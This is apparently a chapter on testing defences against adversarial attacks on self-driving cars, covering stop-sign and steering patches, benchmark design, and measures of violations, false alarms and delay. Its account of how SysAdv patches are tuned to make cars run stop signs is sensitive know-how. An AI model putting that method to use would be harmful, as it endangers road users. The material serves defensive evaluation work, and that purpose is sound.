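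A driving system's familiarity with the hazards on a route seems to matter more than its familiarity with the streets. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of routes in Town 13. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic but differ in one respect, for example an animal on the road in place of a pedestrian. Averaged over seven driving systems, the success rate fell by 22.8% on the changed routes. For SimLingo, which uses a single camera, it fell from 79% to 55%.

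A defence benchmark should hold back some hazards as well as some streets for testing. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) uses no data from its test towns for training, fine-tuning or choosing the final model. The same rule makes sense for the defence, because a patch finder trained on images of a junction may have learned what that junction looks like without a patch.

Löwens and colleagues also identified routes that are unsuitable for testing a camera defence. They replaced the planner's current camera input with stored information from earlier drives at the same place, so it knew the road layout but couldn't see the traffic. It still completed 21 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes, including all five on which a car joins a motorway ahead, where it had learned to slow down every time. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that judges only a few seconds of driving, it scored 91.1, against 93.7 with cameras. If a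 car can pass a test without seeing the traffic, an attack that hides other vehicles may not change the result, and a useless defence would then look as good as an effective one.

### Ordinary traffic, natural hazards and hostile drivers

Other road users appear in a test as ordinary traffic, natural hazards or attackers. In ordinary traffic, they drive, walk and make small mistakes at normal rates. Natural hazards, such as a deer or a completely blocked road, are rare and involve no intent to harm the car. A hostile driver is an attacker, so the driver's manoeuvres belong in the threat model along with patches and lasers.

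Careless and hostile drivers can both cut in suddenly, and the two may look identical on video. Their cut-ins differ in timing and frequency, because a hostile driver can wait until a patch has confused the car and can repeat whatever manoeuvre worked best, whereas a careless driver cuts in more or less at random. A tester should therefore average the results over many careless cut-ins, but search for the hostile cut-in that does the most harm.

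Benchmarks such as Bench2Drive stage a hazard in every run, so their failure rates apply only when the hazard occurs. If a deer steps out in front of a car once every 10,000 kilometres, and the car hits 20% of these deer, it will hit one every 50,000 kilometres on average. Staging the deer is still worthwhile, because waiting for one to appear by chance would waste thousands of runs.

Natural hazards can cause larger failures than many attacks. When Gerstenecker and colleagues' test called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road or staying behind people walking in the lane, a combined measure of driving score and success fell by an average of 54% for the four best systems. In one scenario, a wall blocks the road, and four of the five versions show a life-size picture of a road on the wall. All four systems, including the one with LiDAR, fell from a nearly perfect result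 to zero. A mural at the end of a street would be a natural hazard, but if someone put up such a wall to cause crashes, it would be an attack, and the tester would vary the picture to find the most harmful one.

The stop-sign team's runs include ordinary traffic and some natural obstructions but no hostile drivers, who are outside its threat model.

### Setting up the cells

To choose the cells, the team starts from the operational design domain, which states the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the car should operate. The team turns each of these into a factor with a few levels, including the extremes. Suppose the manufacturer intends the stop-sign car for town and suburban roads with limits up to 60 km/h, by day and night, in rain and fog but not in snow. The team chooses five speeds (20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h), three kinds of light (day, dusk and night) and three kinds of weather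 (dry, rain and fog). The combinations make 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 cells.

Pairwise coverage needs fewer cells than testing every combination. Each pair of levels from two different factors, such as night and fog or 50 km/h and rain, must occur in at least one cell. The team numbers the speeds $i$ from 0 to 4, the lights $j$ from 0 to 2, and the weather 0 for dry, 1 for rain and 2 for fog. Each combination of speed and light becomes one cell, whose weather is $(i+j)$ modulo 3, the remainder after dividing $i+j$ by 3. This gives 15 cells.

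| Speed | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | Dry | Rain | Fog |
| 30 km/h | Rain | Fog | Dry |
| 40 km/h | Fog | Dry | Rain |
| 50 km/h | Dry | Rain | Fog |
| 60 km/h | Rain | Fog | Dry |

Each speed occurs with every lighting level and every type of weather, and each lighting level occurs with every type of weather. This requires at least 15 cells, because speed and lighting alone form 15 pairs. Adding a fourth factor with three levels, such as traffic density, would raise the number of possible combinations to 135, but the same 15 cells could still cover every pair if traffic followed $(2i+j)$ modulo 3. However, failures become harder to trace to a cause as more factors share the 15 cells. The team therefore keeps traffic sparse and uses a straight approach to the junction in all of them.

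Pairwise coverage leaves out 30 of the 45 combinations of speed, light and weather, including 60 km/h at night in rain. If headlight glare off a wet patch hides the sign for about a second, a car at 40 km/h may still have enough frames left to detect it, while a car at 60 km/h has none. The 15 tested combinations include rain at night only at 40 km/h, so the team would see no failure and could wrongly conclude that the defence works on wet nights.

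If the car misses the line in the cell for 40 km/h on a rainy night, the cause could be the darkness, the rain, the speed or some combination of them. The team can find out by changing one factor at a time in a few extra runs. In a later round of testing, it can set the weather with $(i+j+1)$ modulo 3 to get 15 new cells, and then with $(i+j+2)$ modulo 3 to get the last 15.

Instead of waiting for later rounds, the team should add cells now wherever it has a reason to expect that an attack and a condition will interact. For the stop sign, it adds three:

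- 60 km/h at night in rain, with few useful frames and headlights reflecting off the wet patch.
- 50 km/h in low sun on a dry day, with glare on the sign and shadows of branches that could trigger the masking program.
- 30 km/h on a dry day in dense traffic, with a parked lorry that hides the sign until the car is 25 metres away.

A team testing a defence against steering attacks would add bends and narrow roads, and leave out places where an analysis like Wong and colleagues' shows that such attacks can't work.

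The stop-sign team now has 18 cells and should check that a good driver can pass each one before using them. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran this check with a rule-based program that gets exact positions from the simulator instead of using cameras. It succeeded on 97% of the standard routes and 95% of the changed ones, so the much larger losses of the other systems weren't due to impossible routes.

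In every cell, the team then runs the car with and without the patch, and in each case with and without the defence. These four set-ups per cell make 72 for a single patch, before any repetition. The four share the same junction, traffic and starting position, following the paired design of Fail2Drive. The runs without a patch or a defence show whether the cell is usable. If the car already crosses the line in most of them, for instance because it detects a clean sign too late to brake in fog, a patch can hardly worsen the result. The team should report that cell as a failure of the undefended car and not count it for or against the defence.

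## Measuring what the vehicle does under attack

For each run, the stop-sign team could record whether the masking program found the patch, whether the detector found the sign, or whether the car stopped. These results often differ because later parts of the driving system can make up for the detector's mistakes. If a patch hides the sign in most frames and the car stops anyway, a defence that restores the missing detections will do very well on a detector test without preventing any violations.

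### Five places to measure

In a modular car, an attack has to get through several stages before it does harm, and the team can measure its effect at each stage.

| Stage | What the stop-sign team can record | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patch located | Overlap between the mask and the real patch | Whether the detector can now find the sign |
| Object detected | Share of frames in which the detector finds the sign | Whether the missed frames matter |
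| Object tracked | Whether the tracker still holds the sign when the car has to start braking | Whether the planner acts on it |
| Plan changed | Whether the planned trajectory ends at the stop line | Whether the car follows the plan |
| Vehicle behaviour | Whether the car crosses the line or hits something | Which part of the system failed |

The first two measurements need only a collection of images. The last needs a closed-loop test and is closest to what people care about, but it gives little information about causes.

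Zheng and colleagues found a mismatch between the first two stages in APDE, their patch benchmark. They scored each mask by its overlap with the true patch, which is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. NAPGuard located patches far better than any other defence, but patches succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. With the natural-looking DM-NAP patches, NAPGuard's masks had an overlap of 35% and the detector's average precision (AP) for people was 74. NutNet had an overlap of 13% and an AP of 81, and PAD had an overlap of 19% and an AP of 85.

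Overlap with the patch falls when a mask also covers background, as PAD's masks often do, but a detector can find a person without that background. The defences located large patches more accurately than small ones but restored fewer detections when the patches were large, perhaps because masking a large patch also hides more of the person.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that testers should judge a defence by the average precision (AP) of the attacked object, not by how well the defence locates patches. AP is the better of those two measures, but neither it nor attack success rate shows what a car would do. Both are calculated from the detector's bounding boxes, so it isn't surprising that they agree.

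### Three stop-sign attacks on a complete car

In their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues included an experiment on the later stages. They built PASS, a platform that connects a driving system to a simulator and lets researchers plug in attacks and defences. They tried it on stop-sign attacks because stop signs were the most studied target and nobody had tested the published attacks on a whole driving system.

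They chose three attacks that hide the sign: ShapeShifter, RP2 and Seeing Isn't Believing (SIB). For the first two, they recomputed the patterns and put them on a sign in the simulator. They couldn't reproduce SIB, so they dropped detections at random at the rates its developers had reported, which ranged from 32% to 94% depending on distance. The simulated car approached a junction on a straight urban road at 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 mph, at sunrise, noon or sunset, in sunny, cloudy or rainy weather, which makes 45 combinations. They ran each set-up ten times and published the averages.

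The attacks were very effective when measured by the detector's output. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, and in nearly every frame of its best 50-frame stretch. At 10 mph, RP2 and SIB hid it in all of their best 50 frames, but RP2's rate was only about 55% at 25 mph.

At the level of the whole car, however, RP2 and SIB caused no violations in any combination of conditions. At 10 mph, ShapeShifter made the car drive past the stop sign without stopping, but it never caused a violation at 15 mph or above. When the driving system also took stop signs from a detailed map, ShapeShifter failed at 10 mph too.

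The tracker explains most of this. Once the detector has found the sign in four frames, the tracker creates a track, which the planner treats as a real sign. The tracker deletes the track only after the detector has missed the sign in 40 frames in a row, or 2 seconds at 20 frames a second. If a patch hides the sign completely over the last 10 metres, a car moving at a constant 10 mph takes 2.2 seconds to cover that distance, and the detector misses about 45 frames, enough to delete the track. At 30 mph, the car takes 0.75 seconds and the detector misses only 15 frames, so the track survives and the car keeps braking.

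At 30 mph the patch also takes effect too late. The planner brakes at 3.4 m/s², so the car needs 26 metres to stop and has already been slowing down for 16 metres when the sign disappears. (Slowing down gives the attack more frames than the constant-speed figures suggest, about 49 over the last 10 metres.) ShapeShifter hid the sign for 50 frames in a row at 20 and 25 mph, but the car still stopped in every run. Many of those frames probably came when the car was almost at the line or already stopped there. A count of missed frames doesn't show whether they came early enough to affect whether the car stops.

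A high success rate per frame also doesn't guarantee a long unbroken run of misses. If a patch had an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, the chance of hiding it in 40 given consecutive frames would be $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%. With a 98% chance per frame, it would be about 45%. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier tracking study's estimate that even 98% may not be enough to affect the tracker.

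A defence tested against RP2 on recorded images could have shown a large improvement in detection, but it would not have made the car any safer on this road with this tracker.

Only 16 of the 63 attacks and defences in the survey (25.4%) were tested at the vehicle level. For attacks and defences on camera object detection, the most studied part of the car, the share was 7.4%. In drone security, every attack study in an earlier survey had tested the whole system, and in speech recognition 94% had. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to cost, since a single test vehicle can cost $250,000 and needs somewhere safe to drive. Their survey covers work up to early 2022, and closed-loop tests have become more common since.

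### Attacks designed for the whole system

PASS does not show that stop-sign patches are harmless, because the attacks it tested were not designed to beat a tracker. This is much like testing a defence only with attacks that don't take it into account. Attacks have also been dismissed too early before. Shen and colleagues recall a 2017 paper that said there was no need to worry about adversarial attacks on object detection in cars. Two successful attacks, demonstrated with printed patterns, followed in 2018.

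The first attacks Wang and colleagues tried, including the one described in the first section, caused no violations at 25, 30 or 35 mph either. The team then designed attacks for the whole system, called SysAdv, by changing two things about how the attacker computes the patch.

The first change is to how often the sign appears at each size in the training images. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s=Lf/D$ wide in the image, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. A car at constant speed records the same number of frames for every metre it travels, and for most of those metres the sign is far away and looks small, so the number of frames at each size is proportional to $1/s^2$. Earlier attackers sampled all sizes equally often, which gave too much weight to close-ups. SysAdv samples them in proportion to $1/s^2$.

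The second change leaves out distances that can't affect the outcome. The detector doesn't find even a clean sign beyond a certain distance, and the car can't stop in time if it is closer than the minimum braking distance. SysAdv optimises the patch only for the range in between. The table compares the original attacks with versions that include both changes.

| Attack and detector | Frames missed, all distances | Frames missed, critical range | Runs with a violation |
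|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 25 mph: 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 25 mph: 0% → 40%; 30 mph: 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 25 mph: 0% → 10%; 30 mph: 0% → 80%; 35 mph: 0% → 100% |

Together, the two changes raised violations by about 70 percentage points on average. The new sizes alone raised them by 20 points, and the narrower range alone by 28. The 10% figure is one run out of ten, and that run required an extra term that made the patch smoother.

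Overall detector scores rank the attacks in the wrong order. The original RP2 patch hid the sign in 71% of frames but caused no violations, while the redesigned FTE patch hid it from a different detector in 62% of frames and made the car run the sign every time at 35 mph. The miss rate in the critical range is a better guide to violations, at 33% for RP2 and 57% for FTE.

The older attacks also caused violations under some tracker settings. Wang and colleagues repeated the 35 mph test on YOLOv5 with other settings. Baidu's Apollo deletes a track after 6 missed frames, and Autoware, an open-source driving system, deletes it after 5. With gentle braking, the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's setting and 50% with Autoware's. Over six combinations of tracker and braking, the average violation rate was 18% for the original attack and about 98% for the new one.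 A benchmark that reports an attack as harmless therefore has to state the tracker settings. Keeping tracks longer has a drawback, since a tracker that keeps a hidden sign for 2 seconds will also keep a false one just as long.

Pedestrians were in more danger than the stop-sign results suggest. An existing adversarial T-shirt, computed without either change, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and the SysAdv version did so in 82%. The comparison did not include an ordinary T-shirt, so some of these collisions might have happened without an attack.

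There are two reasons to treat the exact violation rates with caution. First, Wang and colleagues say they included only cases in which the car never ran a clean sign, and three combinations of detector and speed are missing from the results, but an earlier table in the same paper reports no violations with a clean sign at any of the three speeds. Second, the simulation dropped detections at random instead of processing images of the patches. The team set the rates by filming printed signs on a real road and measuring how often the detector found them in each of nine distance bands. Misses in real frames aren't independent, so they can come in longer runs than random draws produce, and a real patch with the same average success could delete the track more often.

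*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gives the gap between detector and vehicle results as a reason to run closed-loop tests on real hardware. It also cites a case with no such gap, in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver could react.

The stop-sign team should also tune its patches for the critical range. At 50 km/h, with braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 24 metres to stop. If the detector finds a clean sign at 45 metres, the patch has to work from 45 to 24 metres, which is about 30 frames. At 20 km/h, the patch has to keep working until the car is about 4 metres from the line. A patch tuned for slow roads may therefore be a poor test on fast ones.

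### Steering attacks that the car ignored

Other parts of a driving system can cancel an attack too. Wong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University attacked TCP, NEAT and Rails, three open-source driving systems from a public CARLA competition. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints from camera images, and a controller turns the waypoints into steering. Both also have a GPS-based rule that steers the car towards the next position on the route if the waypoints point too far away from it.

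On a straight road, patches designed to stop the car did so with all three driving systems, and none completed its route. With TCP, three repeats gave the same result, but the car was not stopped by a patch of random noise or by one computed without allowing for how colours and light look in the simulator.

Steering patches were meant to send the car left into the opposite lane on the same road, or straight on at a right-hand turn. They changed the direction of the predicted waypoints, but TCP and NEAT stayed in their lanes. When Wong and colleagues switched off the GPS rules, TCP left its lane. NEAT still didn't, probably because of its controller.

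They also replaced the predicted direction with a constant left turn, so a weak patch couldn't explain the result. Even then, the cars left their lanes only when the rules were off. TCP's GPS rules are the basis for the earlier estimate that steering attacks can't work in at least 30% of locations in CARLA's simulated Town 2.

The driving tests used only two locations, and the attacker couldn't alter the GPS signal. An attacker who could falsify it might use the same rule to steer the car off course. The rule also checks only direction, which may be why the stopping attacks succeeded.

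If a team adds a patch defence to TCP and measures the predicted direction, the defence could appear to prevent dozens of dangerous swerves that would not have happened even without it. Switching a safeguard off, as Wong and colleagues did, helps to show which part protects the car. If the attack harms the car only when the GPS rule is off, the rule is protecting it. The stop-sign team can do something similar by repeating a few runs with a tracker that deletes the sign after 6 frames instead of 40. These runs belong in a separate table because changing the tracker changes the car being tested.

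Detector results are still useful because software changes. A manufacturer might shorten the tracker's memory to reduce braking for false objects, and an adversarial patch that used to be harmless could then become dangerous. Detector results would give some warning of that, so the team should keep them alongside the vehicle results.

### How the driving score works

As in the previous section, CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty, $P$. Two versions of the penalty are in common use:

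$$P_{1.0}=\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}\qquad\qquad P_{2.1}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j\,n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$. The factors $p_j$ come from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, and the coefficients $c_j$ come from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*.

| Infraction | Factor $p$ (1.0) | Coefficient $c$ (2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
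| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

If a car completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one stop sign, it scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 38.4 in version 1.0 and 80 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.25) = 41.0 in version 2.1. A single infraction lowers the score by nearly the same amount in both versions, but additional infractions lower it less in version 2.1.

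CARLA introduced version 2.1 in March 2025 because competitors had found that they could raise their scores by stopping early. Suppose a car hits one vehicle in each quarter of the route. Under the old formula, it scores 100 × 0.6⁴ = 13 if it finishes, but 50 × 0.6² = 18 if it stops halfway, after two collisions. The new formula gives 26 for finishing and 21 for stopping.

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) analysed this incentive and proposed a normalised score that removes it. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses a normalised score for long routes, where the effect is strongest. Under the old formula, an attack that disables a poor driving system halfway along the route can raise the score, and a defence that keeps the car moving can lower it.

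Both formulas can give the same score to a car that stops safely and a car that crashes. Under either one, a car scores 50 if it runs over a pedestrian and then finishes its route, or if an attack makes it stop safely halfway. The results of Sahu and colleagues include a similar pair. Transfuser scored 69.9 for getting stuck 70% of the way along the route without an infraction, and one of Interfuser's scores of 70.0 was for finishing the route but running a red light.

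The score can also miss a needless stop. In version 1.0, a car can stand still for almost 3 minutes without penalty, because the simulator ends the run only after 180 seconds without action. On a motorway, a stop that long could kill someone. Version 2.1 penalises cars that are much slower than the surrounding traffic, by up to 0.40 for each quarter of the route. Version 2.1 also limits what the stop-sign team would learn from the score, because running the sign, the attacker's only goal, lowers the score by only 20 points.

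Bench2Drive's success rate avoids the arithmetic but, as *PlanT 2.0* points out, doesn't reflect how severe a failure was, so scraping a barrier counts the same as hitting a child.

### Counting each kind of failure

A benchmark can still publish a driving score, so that readers can compare its results with older studies. The main results should be separate counts of four kinds of event:

- Collisions: any contact with a person, vehicle or object. The team also records the speed at impact.
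- Violations: breaches of a traffic rule. For the stop-sign team, this means crossing the line before coming to a standstill.
- Near misses: runs without a collision or violation in which the car had too little margin. The team might count any run in which the car had to brake harder than 5 m/s².
- Needless stops: the car stops or brakes hard although no sign, signal or road user requires it.

Near misses show effects of an attack that a count of violations leaves out. A car at 50 km/h that starts braking 30 metres before the line must decelerate at 3.2 m/s² to stop in time. If a patch delays braking until 18 metres, the car must decelerate at 5.4 m/s². It stops before the line in both cases, but on a slippery road it might slide over the line in the second. Teams might prefer a near-miss limit other than 5 m/s², but they have to fix it in advance, like the success event.

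Each count should then be compared with the undefended baseline. The following numbers are invented, for 20 runs of each set-up at a junction with no other traffic.

| Set-up | Frames missed | Violations | Near misses | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign, no defence | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean sign, defence | 12% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Patch A, no defence | 71% | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Patch A, defence | 15% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
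| Patch B, no defence | 62% | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Patch B, defence | 30% | 5 | 6 | 3 |

The defence reduced the rate of missed frames most against patch A, by 56 percentage points, but patch A never made the car run the sign, so there were no violations to prevent. Against patch B, the rate fell by only 32 points, but the defence prevented 11 of 16 violations. Near misses doubled from three to six, probably because some runs that would have been violations ended in hard braking. Those runs improved, although the near-miss count alone would suggest that the defence made the car less safe.

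The three needless stops also occur when the sign is clean, so the defence causes them, not the patches. The next section covers these false alarms. If the attacker's goal were to make the car stop, the needless stops in the table would count as successes for the attacker.

When the undefended car fails even without an attack, a simple count of failures can't show that the attack made things worse, but the time of the first failure can help. In closed-loop tests of the Alpamayo models, Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that some runs were already unsafe without an attack. Under attack, the car in those runs tended to enter the wrong lane or leave the road earlier. The stop-sign team can log when and where each event happens with almost no extra work.

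The log should also record the earlier stages of every run: the mask's overlap with the patch, the frames in which the detector found the sign, how long the track lasted, and when the planner first issued a stop command. If the defended car runs a stop sign, the team can then find which stage failed. If the mask covered the patch but the detector still missed the sign, the mask may have hidden too much of the sign. If the car was travelling at 50 km/h and the detector found the sign again only 15 metres before the stop line, the defence worked but was too slow.

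## Measuring false alarms, delay and lost performance

A car may drive for years without passing an attacked sign, so most of a defence's drawbacks appear in ordinary driving. In the invented results of the previous section, the defence made the car stop needlessly in 3 of 20 runs with a clean sign. A test should measure these drawbacks as carefully as it measures protection. They include lower accuracy, false alarms, delay, computing load and any harm the car causes when it responds to an alarm.

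### Accuracy and driving without an attack

Zheng and colleagues ran the nine uncertified defences in their patch benchmark on photographs without patches. With no defence, the 11 detectors had a mean AP of 92.7 for people. SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard left this almost unchanged. PAD lowered it to 91.4, Zmask to 91.0, NutNet to 89.4 and Jedi to 87.9, while LGS and DIFFender lowered it to about 86.6. The loss also depends on the detector. NutNet lowered Mask R-CNN's AP by about 1 point and YOLOv7's by more than 8.

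NutNet raises AP under attack from 30.7 to 76.5, but lowers it by an average of 3.3 points on clean images. It would therefore raise the overall average only if more than about 1 image in 15 contained a patch, which is far more than any car will meet. This calculation is crude because it treats all missed objects alike, whereas an attacker picks places where a missed object is dangerous, and many objects missed in ordinary driving are far away or irrelevant. Still, a team shouldn't treat a loss of 3 points on clean images as negligible.

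AP can also stay high when a defence damages the image. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five earlier defences on clean images with the Faster R-CNN detector, and AP never fell by more than 0.7 points. But in attacked street scenes, some of the same defences erased faces and shop windows, and the detector still found the pedestrians. The paper therefore measures the share of masked pixels that lie outside the patch. A clean image has no patch, so that share is 100% whenever the defence masks anything. For clean images, the stop-sign team should instead record how much of the image the program masks and whether the mask touches a road user. It should also compute AP for every class of object, because a mask that removes a cyclist next to the sign doesn't affect the AP for stop signs.

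The team compares the closed-loop runs on a clean sign with and without the defence to see whether any of this changes the driving. It measures violations, hard braking, needless stops and journey time. It adds some long routes with few stop signs, because the masking program searches every frame and could mistake a poster or a patterned coat for a patch anywhere on the road.

### False alarms per hour

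A camera that delivers 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour. A defence that raises a false alarm in 0.1% of clean frames would therefore raise 72 an hour. At 5%, a rate that researchers often accept when they set a threshold, it would raise 3,600, or one a second. Per-frame percentages thus make a defence look better than it would seem to a passenger. AD2, the attack detector from Sahu and colleagues, raised no false alarms in 1,780 attack-free samples, but at 20 samples a second that is only 89 seconds of driving.

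Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is also misleading because it depends on how many of the images are attacked. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) presents ADAV, which first decides whether an image contains a patch. For large patches, the paper reports an accuracy of 88%, a precision of 83% and a recall of 95% (the share of attacked images that raise an alarm). These figures imply that about half the test images were attacked and that roughly 19% of the clean ones raised an alarm. If only one image in 10,000 were attacked, the same detector would raise about 2,000 false alarms for every correct one, and its precision would be 0.05%.

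An obvious remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, with a rate of 0.1% per frame, three in a row would occur about once in 14,000 hours. But a shadow that looks like a patch in one frame usually looks like one in the next. Let $p$ be the share of clean frames with a false alarm, $r$ the chance that another false alarm follows in the next frame, $f$ the frame rate and $k$ the number of alarms required in a row. The number of false responses per hour is then

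$$F_k=3600\,f\,p\,(1-r)\,r^{\,k-1}$$

The table compares the independent case, $r=p$, with $r=0.8$, again for $p=0.1\%$ and 20 frames a second. The last two columns give the time from the first alarm to the last and the distance the car covers in that time at 50 km/h.

| Alarms required in a row | False responses per hour if independent | If $r=0.8$ | Wait | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 14 | 0 s | 0 m |
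| 3 | 0.00007 | 9 | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
| 10 | Practically 0 | 1.9 | 0.45 s | 6 m |
| 34 | Practically 0 | 0.009 | 1.65 s | 23 m |

With $r=0.8$, the three-frame rule removes only about a third of the false responses. To get below one false response in 100 hours, the rule would have to require 34 alarms in a row. In that time the car travels almost 24 metres, the distance it needs to stop.

Long runs of correct alarms are also hard to get. A defence with an independent 90% chance of flagging each attacked frame needs 350 frames on average, or more than 17 seconds, to produce 34 alarms in a row. A rule such as "30 alarms in the last 40 frames" allows gaps, but it still takes at least a second and a half. If developers can lower the false-alarm rate per frame, that is better than waiting longer.

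The team can estimate $p$ and $r$ from recordings of ordinary driving, since counting alarms doesn't require a closed loop. It should count a continuous run of alarms as one event and report events per hour, with separate figures for rain, low sun and night. It should use the same threshold and rule in the attack tests. Otherwise, developers could report few false alarms at a strict setting and many detected attacks at a loose one.

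### Delay and computing load

A defence can delay the car's reaction even when it never raises a false alarm. Zheng and colleagues measured the time each defence takes per image. The table shows some of their results and how far a car travels in that time at 50 km/h.

| Defence | Time per image | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 44 ms | 0.6 m |
| Adyolo | 62 ms | 0.9 m |
| NutNet | 71 ms | 1.0 m |
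| Zmask | 417 ms | 5.8 m |
| PAD | About 30 s | About 420 m |

Of these five, only SAC finishes within the 50 milliseconds between frames. A second processor could help a slower defence keep up by working on alternate frames, but each result would still arrive just as late. The team should therefore report both frames processed per second and the delay from image to output.

An average delay also isn't enough, because it can hide scans that take too long. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a defence against mirrors that mislead LiDAR, reports the whole distribution. Running as a single thread on a server processor, the defence took 93 milliseconds per scan on average, but only 72.3% of scans finished within 100 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% took about 130 or more. With eight threads, the average was 56 milliseconds and 99.5% of scans met the limit. With sixteen, the average rose to 64 milliseconds.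 At ten scans a second, even the eight-thread version would miss the limit about 180 times an hour. The processor was also running little else, whereas a car's computer has to run the rest of the driving system at the same time.

Delay may also depend on whether the defence detects a problem. Zhang and colleagues report that GuardAD, a safeguard for driving systems built on language models, raised the average time per decision from 1.36 to 1.77 seconds for one model and from 2.75 to 3.54 for another. But correcting a decision requires running the model again, so in the dangerous cases the first model probably takes at least 2.7 seconds. The ADAV paper measured speed separately on clean and attacked images, which every benchmark should do. Zhang and colleagues report that PoseGuard, which checks data shared between cars, adds less than 5 milliseconds, but they measured this on a server with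 a powerful graphics card.

Few early developers considered these drawbacks. In their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues assessed how easily a manufacturer could install the defences in the eight papers that included them. Seven needed no change to the car's hardware and four added negligible delay, but only two added negligible computing load. Two needed no model training, and three needed no extra dataset. One defence, which compares LiDAR with stereo cameras, couldn't keep up with the sensors' frame rate, and some of the other papers gave too little information to judge the delay.

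For the stop-sign defence, the team measures delay on the car's own computer with all the driving software running. It records the median delay, the slowest 1% and the share of frames that miss the deadline, along with memory and power use and any slowdown in other programs.

### How AdROD trades speed for protection

AdROD, which Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, shows how a defence's speed can affect whether the car stops. It protects an ordinary detector, YOLO-small, with a HyperNetwork, a neural network whose outputs are the weights of another network. Generating all of YOLO-small's weights would take a HyperNetwork with 635 million parameters. AdROD generates only a correction to them:

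$$\Theta'=\Theta+BA$$

Here $\Theta$ is the weight matrix of one layer, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that the HyperNetwork computes from random numbers. Because $B$ has only four columns and $A$ only four rows, about 10 million parameters are enough. AdROD uses the same random numbers to shuffle the pixels within each 4-by-4 block, in a different order for each colour. The generated detectors learn to process these shuffled images during training, which uses only clean images.

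Varying the weights and shuffling the pixels work much better together than separately. A patch tuned for the whole driving system succeeded in 70.5% of images with neither, 61.3% with varied weights alone, 49.8% with shuffled pixels alone and 19.5% with both. But when Wu and colleagues kept every object that any of the ten detectors reported, AP on clean images fell from 56.2 to 42.4, partly because the detectors' false detections accumulated.

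AdROD-I, the version that runs all the time, is more selective. It keeps detections with a confidence of at least 0.5. Below that, it keeps only the ten candidates on which the detectors disagree most, because a patch tends to fool only some detectors, while ordinary false detections tend to appear in all of them. It then adds the results of the original detector. This restores AP on clean images to 54.1.

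The price is speed. If the original detector takes time $\lambda$ per frame, AdROD-I with $K$ generated detectors takes

$$T_{\text{I}}=(1.148K+1.63)\,\lambda$$

Running each detector accounts for 0.938 of the 1.148, and generating its weights and shuffling the image account for the other 0.21. With $K=10$, the total is 13.11 times the original. Wu and colleagues report that the frame rate dropped from 66.9 to 5.4 frames a second on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles.

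AdROD-II, the on-demand version, normally runs only the original detector and a tracker. When an object vanishes abruptly for three frames, AdROD-II generates detectors one at a time and stops as soon as one of them finds the object again. With $k$ detectors, a frame takes

$$T_{\text{II}}=(1.21k+1.03)\,\lambda$$

While no object is missing, $k$ is zero and the computer handles 68.7 frames a second. That is faster than the 66.9 reported for the undefended detector. The 66.9 may come from a separate measurement, because the rates for both versions of AdROD fit an undefended rate of about 70.8. Under attack, AdROD-II averages 13.9 frames a second, or 72 milliseconds per frame, which Wu and colleagues compare with a deadline of 100 milliseconds. But by their formula, a frame that needs five detectors takes about 100 milliseconds, and one that needs all ten takes about 185.

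The three-frame wait is a compromise between false activations and protection. In the outdoor test with a printed patch, the attack succeeded in 3.3% of frames when AdROD-II reacted after one missed frame, 5.8% after three and 7.9% after five. But when it reacted after one, almost every momentary miss by the detector set off the defence.

### Stop-sign tests at different speeds and frame rates

Wu and colleagues also tested AdROD in closed loop, using the OpenCDA driving system and the CARLA simulator. The car approached a stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h. Perception and control each ran 20 times a second. The car began to stop once it detected the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. When there was no patch, it stopped safely at every speed, with or without AdROD.

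With a patch on the sign, the undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. With either version of AdROD, it missed none up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it still missed none with AdROD-I, but rarely missed one with AdROD-II. AdROD-II left slightly more room before the line at 20 to 35 km/h, because it follows the sign continuously once activated, but AdROD-I left more at 40 km/h.

Wu and colleagues then ran perception less often to imitate an overloaded computer, but kept control at 20 updates a second. Between 20 and 30 km/h, the defended car had almost no missed or marginal stops at any perception rate. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I still had no missed stops, but AdROD-II had more missed and marginal stops when perception ran at 5 to 10 updates a second.

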